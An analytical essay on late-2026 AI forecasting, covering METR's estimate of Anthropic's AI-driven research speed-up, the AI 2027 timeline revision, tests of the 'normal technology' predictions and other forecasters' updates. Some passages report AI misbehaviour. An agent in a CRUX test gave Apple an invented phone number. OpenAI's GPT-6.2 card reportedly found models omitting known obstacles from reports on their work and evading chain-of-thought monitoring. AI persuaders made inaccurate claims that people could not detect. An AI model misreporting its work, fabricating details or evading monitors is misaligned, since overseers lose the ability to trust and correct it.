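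Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together. So seeing the redacted evidence might not remove readers' doubts.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies meter AI use. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The check had little to do with how fast AI is progressing, but it would have been useful to anyone worried about where that progress leads.

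### How METR arrived at a factor of two

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the evidence for a faster trend comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher one because it included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

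The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation would make the acceleration partly an artifact.

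The 1.9 also depends on the starting rate, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for those years would have been 25% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5 with no change in the recent models. The AECI also favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on messier work. But some growth rates seemed to have risen further very recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

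Most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Their judgement drew on the redacted evidence as well as the index. They had started out thinking a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power.

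METR then guessed that AI had caused "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration. The public part of its argument consists mainly of ruling out other causes. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR thought such causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

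Staff surveys gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. The 80% is therefore mostly an expert guess, and little public evidence would contradict an estimate of 60%.

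### Which formula gives 1.7

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two numbers into an estimate that AI alone would raise the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. The most literal calculation gives 1.8. If progress runs at twice the historical rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would add 0.8 to the original rate of 1.

There are at least two other ways to divide the credit. The first treats AI and the other causes as factors that multiply, and gives AI 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The second divides Anthropic's pace by what it would be without AI. If the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, AI's contribution is 2/1.2.

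| Overall pace | Share of the extra: 1 + 0.8(x − 1) | Multiplying factors: x^0.8 | With AI against without: x / (1 + 0.2(x − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.14 |

With an overall pace of 2, the second and third formulas give results that round to 1.7. The first gives that result only with the 1.9 from the index. The choice of formula hardly matters, because the answer varies from about 1.2 to well over 2 across METR's own range for the overall pace.

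Saying that AI has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger claim than saying that it has made employees 1.7 times as productive. If, as in the April 2025 model, half of AI progress comes from software and AI speeds up only that half, software progress must run at 2.4 times its old rate to bring the total to 1.7. If software progress also rose only with the square root of research labor (an assumption for illustration), the staff would have to get nearly six times as much done.

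### "5 months ahead" of the scenario

The team next compared 1.7 with the AI-driven pace in AI 2027. The scenario's fictional company reaches that pace in about April 2027, so the team concluded that Anthropic was five months ahead.

This step depends on how one converts between overall progress and algorithmic progress. The fictional company's speed-ups, 1.5 in early 2026 and about 5 in March 2027, apply only to algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic speed-up of 2.4. If the fictional company's speed-up grows exponentially between the two dates, it reaches 2.4 in about August 2026, so METR's figure would put Anthropic slightly behind the scenario. To get a lead of five months, one has to assume that faster algorithms contribute much less to overall progress.

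The claim also concerns only one measure. In August, the team estimated that overall progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. November 2026 is 19 months after the scenario's start, so that estimate would put the real world between the scenario's May and September 2026. The new measure puts it at the scenario's April 2027.

The team's rule for stretching the scenario shows why the lead shouldn't be treated as the overall pace. Reaching month 24 of the story in 19 months is about 1.26 times the story's speed. At that speed, the Automated Coder (AC), which the rule puts about 20 months into the story, would have arrived in August 2026, when Kokotajlo was still forecasting one for 2028. To apply the rule properly, the team would have to grade the full list of predictions again, and five days after METR's report it hadn't published a new grade.

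### From 1.7 to an SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the current pace to a date.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
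| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only simulations that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method is the easiest to follow. Once an AI can do the coding, it still needs to acquire research taste. If that would take two years at the old rate of progress, a company going twice as fast will finish in one, even without speeding up further. The table gives two dates because the team ran the calculation with and without uncertainty in the inputs. The straight-line method is the least speculative argument for a date in 2027, but it still requires an estimate of how far today's AI is from a top researcher.

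The last method gives the earliest date. The team took the thousands of simulated futures from its August model, discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate, and looked at when an SAR arrived in the rest. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That may overstate AI's ability, since Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training.

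When the team also required simulations to have a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The typical simulation that reached 1.7 in November had been speeding up more sharply than a rise from 1.2 in May implies, and would have kept doing so. The February date therefore relies partly on faster past acceleration than the team thinks took place.

The methods are also less independent than the table suggests. The straight-line and filtered-model results both depend on the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so an error in METR's figure would affect both. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more computing power, which is disputed. The method that relies most directly on employees' reports gives a date outside 2027, even though such reports tend to be too optimistic. But it assumes steady exponential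 growth, which the authors consider too cautious.

The available forecasts for the individual authors are these.

| Forecaster | Before METR's report | On 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | SAR: 50% before 2029 | SAR likely in 2027 |
| Lifland | SAR: median about 2030 | SAR: median 2027 |
| Halstead | AC, an easier milestone: 60% by January 2030 | SAR likely in 2027 |

They also gave TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", was much bolder. The "after all" could mislead readers, because 2027 was originally a mode, the single most likely year. Now at least Lifland's median for an SAR falls in that year too.

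All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same post the authors called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They could prevent later arguments about whether the forecast failed by saying now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to count as substantial.

Lifland also wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. METR had measured speed and found nothing new about whether AIs will have the goals their developers intend. The worry increased because there was less time, and the team already thought companies were not on track to align an SAR.

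### Did the revision follow a declared condition?

No one on the team had written how a doubled pace at Anthropic would change the forecast. Kokotajlo had named continual learning as something that would change his mind, and the team had promised to add new METR time horizons to its model.

The August model did contain an answer, though. Each of its simulations has both a pace of progress in November 2026 and a date for an SAR, so anyone could have worked out beforehand what date went with a pace of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues did this when they filtered the old model by the new figure, without changing its parameters, before considering how to rebuild it. They had published no such breakdown for the April or August revisions. The November revision moved in the direction this implied condition indicated.

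The size is harder to judge. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a pace of 1.7 or more in November 2026. When a forecaster gets a result that surprising, the measurement may be wrong, or the model may be. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the true pace was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was lower. These numbers are invented, but METR's wide range makes some chance of error reasonable. Starting from 4%, the probability that the pace really was 1.7 should then rise to

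(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

That would be a large update, but a forecaster who trusted the August model would still think the true pace was probably lower. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 treats the pace as known. The team can justify giving those simulations more weight if it no longer trusts the August model, and it does now think the model was wrong. It considered several explanations for the error but reached no strong conclusion. If the model is wrong, though, the February 2027 date also deserves less trust, because it comes from that model's simulations.

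As another check, the uplift formula from August would put an AC four months away if the new survey figure of 12 is used as the present uplift and Kokotajlo's other August inputs are kept. But Kokotajlo had discounted such surveys before. Anthropic's April figure was 4 and his estimate was 2, so he counted only a third of the claimed gain above 1. The same discount turns 12 into about 4.7 and puts an AC about a year away, in late 2027 instead of the spring of 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the survey asked about productivity in general rather than coding. It still supports an earlier date, though a smaller move than Lifland's.

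The authors seem to have partly followed an implied condition. The old model determined the direction of the revision, and the authors used their judgement to decide how far to trust METR, the model and the simpler extrapolations. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, which they thought very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Was the update overdue, or overdone?

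Mowshowitz thought it was some of both. In a second post on thezvi, he argued that many people were making an update they should have made earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in late September.

AI 2027's delay in updating is partly defensible. Its August forecast came out before that document, so the delay was at most about seven weeks, and its team could reasonably give more weight to METR than to a company describing its own progress. But most of METR's data came from Anthropic, so the report was an independent interpretation of the evidence rather than an independent measurement. Readers who had already believed Anthropic should have changed their forecasts less in November than those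 who had not.

Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised their forecasts after the report.

Mowshowitz disagreed with the team about the odds, putting an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without any effort to slow down, nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He was cautious because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move a date a long way. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough for such differences to matter.

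His two complaints are compatible, since someone can be late to notice an acceleration and then extrapolate it too confidently. The practical difference between Mowshowitz and the team may be small. A 45% chance and a 55% chance of an SAR in 2027 call for much the same preparation, even though only the 55% forecast puts the median in 2027.

### How far Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic had said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its statements became less reassuring over the next three months.

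| When | Source | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August 2026 | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but plausibly above 2 |
| Late September 2026 | Opus 5.5 document | At least 1.5 |
| By early November 2026 | Haiku 5.5 document | About 1.7 |
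| Early November 2026 | Stock-market filing | It "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

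The factor of two matters because Anthropic has made it a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its AI becomes more capable. 80,000 Hours notes that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on what has to double. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains the policy's two-part test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs. On this reading, AI doesn't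 have to supply the whole doubling, so METR's estimate of about a twofold overall speedup, mostly due to AI, would be enough. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

METR's central estimates imply that AI alone made research 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which falls short if AI alone must double the pace. Anthropic could therefore accept those estimates and still truthfully say that AI had not made its research twice as fast. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster during a sustained part of that period, the ratio defined in the policy would be lower.

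Some of the remaining difference comes from the dates. The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, while METR's estimate is for October and includes models that finished training in between. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

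Anthropic and METR disagree much less about the measurements than their public statements suggest. By the most literal formula, a pace of 1.7 instead of 1.9 would lower the AI-driven part from about 1.7 to 1.6, which is a small change compared with METR's uncertainty. They differ more clearly over how Anthropic should have described a result so close to its own threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

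## How the normal-technology conditions have fared

By late November 2026, no result had clearly met any of Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions as worded. But AI had beaten people at tasks close to the ones they named, and AI companies were making bigger claims about AI's part in its own development. The table compares each main condition with the nearest result.

| Condition | Nearest result | Verdict |
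|---|---|---|
| AI clearly beats trained people at getting others to act against their own self-interest | AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions, and canvassers at raising donations of up to £1 | Not tested |
| AI clearly beats trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly teams with simple tools | An AI came third in a Metaculus Cup, behind two people | Not met by this result |
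| Someone achieves recursive self-improvement (RSI) | AI speeds up AI research, but people still run it | Not met, unless "RSI" is taken loosely |
| AI companies let AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums | Anthropic reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its research work, under supervision | Partly met at most |
| By the end of 2026, a general assistant works well without special setup | An agent published an iPhone app and made two errors | Open |
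| Cyberattackers gain on defenders | OpenAI gives its newest models its "Critical" rating for cyber capabilities | Unclear, since defenders can use AI too |
| Someone develops and deploys strong AGI by about 2035 | Even the AI 2027 authors still place it in the future | Not met, with about nine years left |

### Persuasion

Earlier studies had suggested that AI could match online crowd workers at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade across 18,978 text conversations.

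In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

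| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
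| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practicing against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The most persuasive people in each group won up to £1,000, except the online workers, whose best performers got £10. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and none of the estimates was above AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

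These results easily cover the "trained humans" part of the prediction, but not the part about self-interest. Someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't acted. Donating costs money, but participants earned £1 in about five minutes at the study's rate of pay, and many people are glad to give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, so dismissing this one would be consistent with that.

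The study is stronger evidence against the reason they gave for the prediction, which was that people already persuade about as well as anyone could. People don't in text chat, where the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI argued no better word for word, but at full speed it could fit about three times as many checkable claims into a conversation as it could when slowed down.

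Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the human persuaders should have tools too. The researchers had disabled copy and paste to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap. But a fraudster who uses AI has no reason to slow it down. Inaccurate claims also persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is worrying because fraudsters usually have to deceive people to get them to harm themselves.

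When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The fading matters for election campaigns, but less for fraud, where the victim only has to pay once. The study is still some evidence that AI would beat skilled people at harmful persuasion, though nobody has tested this.

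### Forecasting

To match the terms of the forecasting prediction, a result would have to show AI beating trained people on geopolitical questions by a meaningful margin.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, partly meets this condition. Top human forecasters and AIs compete on about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in a 2026 round, people took the first two places and an AI built by Preseen came third. A few top superforecasters told the blog they were no longer confident they could beat the AIs.

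Third place behind two people doesn't refute the prediction. An outright win by an AI wouldn't either, because a worse forecaster can win by luck when there are only fifty questions. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. The one who says 70% is worse, but will get the better Brier score if at least 13 of the 50 events fail to happen, which has a 19% chance. With 297 questions, the chance of the worse forecaster winning falls to about 2%.

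Metaculus scored that many questions in its spring 2026 tournament comparing bots with professional forecasters. With 173 bots entered, the top one was probably lucky as well as good. A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would use about as many questions, all on geopolitics, and compare one AI, named in advance, with a trained team using its usual tools.

Some researchers have claimed that AI already equals or beats human forecasters, but they relied on backtests, in which an AI forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that backtests are unreliable because information from after the event can leak into what the AI reads, and many of the papers report such problems. In one backtest with 177 questions, the AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. The AI beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a formula that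 adjusts all of a forecaster's probabilities to match how often events happen. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999.

In its simplest form, Platt scaling raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. This can help an AI whose forecasts are too close to 50%. It might have improved the crowd's forecasts too, but the researchers didn't apply it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't decided how much allowance to make for poor calibration, and in this backtest that choice determines whether the AI or the crowd scores better.

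### CRUX

The normal-technology authors have also looked for results that might surprise them. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Its 17 members, including Narayanan, come from universities, government, civil society and industry, and have quite different expectations of AI.

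In CRUX's tests, people may help an agent that gets stuck on something incidental, and researchers examine its logs afterwards. CRUX aims to find out what AI can do at its best, even if that is expensive, because cheap products may soon be able to do the same. Benchmarks can underestimate this ability because, for example, a CAPTCHA might stop an agent that could otherwise have done the whole job.

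In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy, but the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded, but it forgot where to find the right login details and gave Apple an invented phone number. A person had to step in for one of these errors.

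The test cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app. Kapoor and colleagues took the result as both an early sign of a useful ability and a warning that spammers could flood the App Store. They told Apple about the result a month before publishing it.

This comes fairly close to the costly but reliable agent that Narayanan told Cotra would convince him, but the test didn't establish reliability. CRUX ran it once, and an agent would have to succeed 29 times in a row before researchers could be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. The invented phone number is also a bad sign, because few people would want an assistant that might make up a passport number while booking their flight.

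Narayanan's condition about a general assistant expires at the end of 2026. It requires an assistant that he would want to use, so only he can say whether it has been met.

The second test was about AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

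Narayanan took the research to show that agents lacked creativity and judgment, among other things. That fits his view that people will still be needed after AI can do the tasks they hand over. But there were only two papers, and researchers who have worked on a question may favor their own approach. Narayanan also didn't rely on these weaknesses when he argued against an intelligence explosion, because AI developers might soon overcome them.

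### What would count as achieving RSI?

Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote about RSI left the term undefined, and people use it for at least four things.

| Meaning of RSI | Evidence by November 2026 | Achieved? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an important input to building better AI | METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration | Yes |
| AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress | METR's central estimate is close to this, with wide uncertainty | Perhaps, at one company |
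| AI builds its successors without people | OpenAI said in September that this wasn't happening | No |
| Each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going by itself | Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback is | Not shown |

The first meaning is too weak to be what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls it "weak recursion" and notes that people have long used AI to improve AI. The author opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, but worries that fear of this is turning people against ordinary uses of AI in research.

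The third meaning fits the condition most naturally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can fully build their own successors, and Narayanan's "full RSI" is a similarly closed loop. His definition is therefore no stricter than the companies' own.

The fourth meaning is separate, because an AI could build its successor alone and still get less out of each round than the last. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple formula shows what this could mean. Suppose one unit of AI progress leads to *r* further units through better research. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

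1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help speeds up progress by only 11% to 25%. Naam wrote this before METR's report on Anthropic. If AI makes progress there 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, as METR's figures suggest, the same formula gives an *r* just over 0.4. The formula is far cruder than either analysis, but by this measure the feedback is much stronger than Naam thought and still less than half as strong as it must be for a self-sustaining process.

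### The companies' own claims

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's own models rated the work. People also still supervised it. A higher level on the chart, which Narayanan understood as full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. No figure on the chart could by itself show RSI in his sense.

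The chart is more relevant to the condition he gave Cotra about AI companies putting AI in charge of teams, procurement and large sums of money. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is movement toward what he described, though leading a piece of research under supervision isn't the same as managing a team, and the chart doesn't cover procurement or money. When he commented on the chart, he thanked Anthropic for its transparency and argued that nobody was close to an intelligence explosion, but didn't mention what he had told Cotra.

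OpenAI made its own claim two months later, in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. It determined that one of its two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released outside the company to do so. It determined that the other, GPT-6.2 Sol, doesn't meet the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes both ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

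High is below Critical, the rating that OpenAI gave both models for cybersecurity. So OpenAI claims that Astra can seriously help with AI research, not that it can do the research alone. The condition also depends on what someone has achieved with the model, while the rating covers only what the model can do.

Other findings in the card, as Mowshowitz quotes them, fit less well with the normal-technology safety argument. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they can oversee the overall process at enough points. That works only if they can tell what the AI has done. OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Neither test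 result is a loss of control, but both make it harder to rely on a few checkpoints.

### What Narayanan said in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an example and said people should take it seriously. But he said he wasn't very worried about it, because no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

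This is partly a concession. In September 2025, the possibility that recursive self-improvement would prove the authors wrong appeared in a footnote to a post on AI as Normal Technology. By July 2026, it was part of the first of the talk's three main arguments.

But the new wording could also protect the thesis. Under the footnote, RSI would be evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor had been wrong all along, whereas "unless and until" would let them say that the framework had been right about the world before RSI and no longer applied. Readers would then learn much less from its failure. It would be fairer to hold them to the footnote, since it came first and they don't seem to have withdrawn it.

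Narayanan's September comment on Anthropic's chart added two arguments, the first based on a precedent from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Narayanan said many companies had since basically reached that point but still needed engineers. They were releasing software only moderately faster, and it wasn't clear that users were better off. He expects the same when AI leads nearly all the tasks in AI research.

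He calls his second argument the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse, because researchers who use similar models end up with similar ideas.

METR's report is evidence against applying either argument to Anthropic, because METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast, not only that its employees were busier. Narayanan could answer that METR's finding covers well-specified tasks and that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. The first point is reasonable, but the second would let him discount almost any measurement of faster progress, so he would have to say which measure he would accept and how long he would need to wait for it.

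Both of his statements predate METR's report, so they don't show how he or Kapoor interprets it. His list of things people often confuse puts "faster progress" before RSI, so the report wouldn't meet the condition under the definition he was already using.

In line with this condition, he also proposed that governments focus on closed-loop RSI instead of regulating AI by the amount of computing power used in training. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely. A regulator would need a definition of closed-loop RSI that outsiders could check, and that definition would also give his footnote the clear test it lacks.

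### Has the bar moved?

The best case for Narayanan and Kapoor is that most of their wording predates the evidence. They specified self-interest, trained people and geopolitical events in the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results. On an ordinary reading, debates about British policy don't meet those conditions.

Narayanan and Kapoor can also point to new evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration,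 because Anthropic hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Critics have the stronger case on RSI, because Narayanan drew his distinctions only in response to a chart showing automation rising quickly. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. If that is right, the condition could go from clearly unmet to met within months, without any agreed warning sign in between.

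Mowshowitz also stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This is weaker evidence against Narayanan than it sounds, because METR looked inside one AI company, Anthropic, and the bottlenecks he cares about are mostly outside it. Those bottlenecks could delay the effects of Anthropic's research on everyone else without slowing the research itself.

The software precedent also supports both sides. By Narayanan's own account, many companies went from hoping that AI would write nearly all their code to having it do so in about a year. He and Kapoor had said that such extremely fast adoption would matter. He can reply that diffusion also includes changes in how firms work and what customers get, which are still slow. Software is also an easy case, because programmers can test code before they release it and often undo mistakes afterwards. His reply would be much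 less convincing if hospitals or courts handed over their work to AI as quickly.

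## How other forecasters revised, and why

Ryan Greenblatt, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel revised their forecasts in the same directions as AI 2027, at about the same times and after seeing much the same evidence. Forecasters on Metaculus moved the other way for part of the period. Greenblatt is the most useful comparison because, before 2026 began, he wrote down what he would conclude from each of several ways the year could go.

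| When | Forecaster | Earlier view | New view | Stated reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress | Full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely | Progress in 2025 wasn't unusually fast | Evidence followed without a prior condition |
| February 2026 | Greenblatt | About 15% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% | Better models than he expected, and very large software tasks | Condition met and followed, in part |
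| November 2026 | Christiano | In 2023, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 | About a third for superintelligence within a year | AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report | Evidence followed without a prior condition |
| November 2026 | Patel | "Moderately bearish in the short term" | Shorter timelines | METR's report | Evidence followed without a prior condition |

### Greenblatt's conditions for 2026

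In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, written that autumn, Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He took it to mean that AI could do AI research, most remote scientific work and most remote office work with almost no human help. He would count the prediction as false if AI plainly couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

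He didn't want to wait that long to find out, so he worked out what would have to happen along the way. He started from AI 2027, in which AI reaches roughly the required level in September 2027. In October 2025, he thought the real world was about four months behind the scenario, which put it at the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before AI reaches that level. Those 27 months of progress would have to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, or about 60% of the time the scenario allows.

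| Date | What powerful AI by March 2027 would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive, and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as productive, and two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as productive, and tasks of many months |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes massive, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the Rust compiler from scratch in C |
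| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

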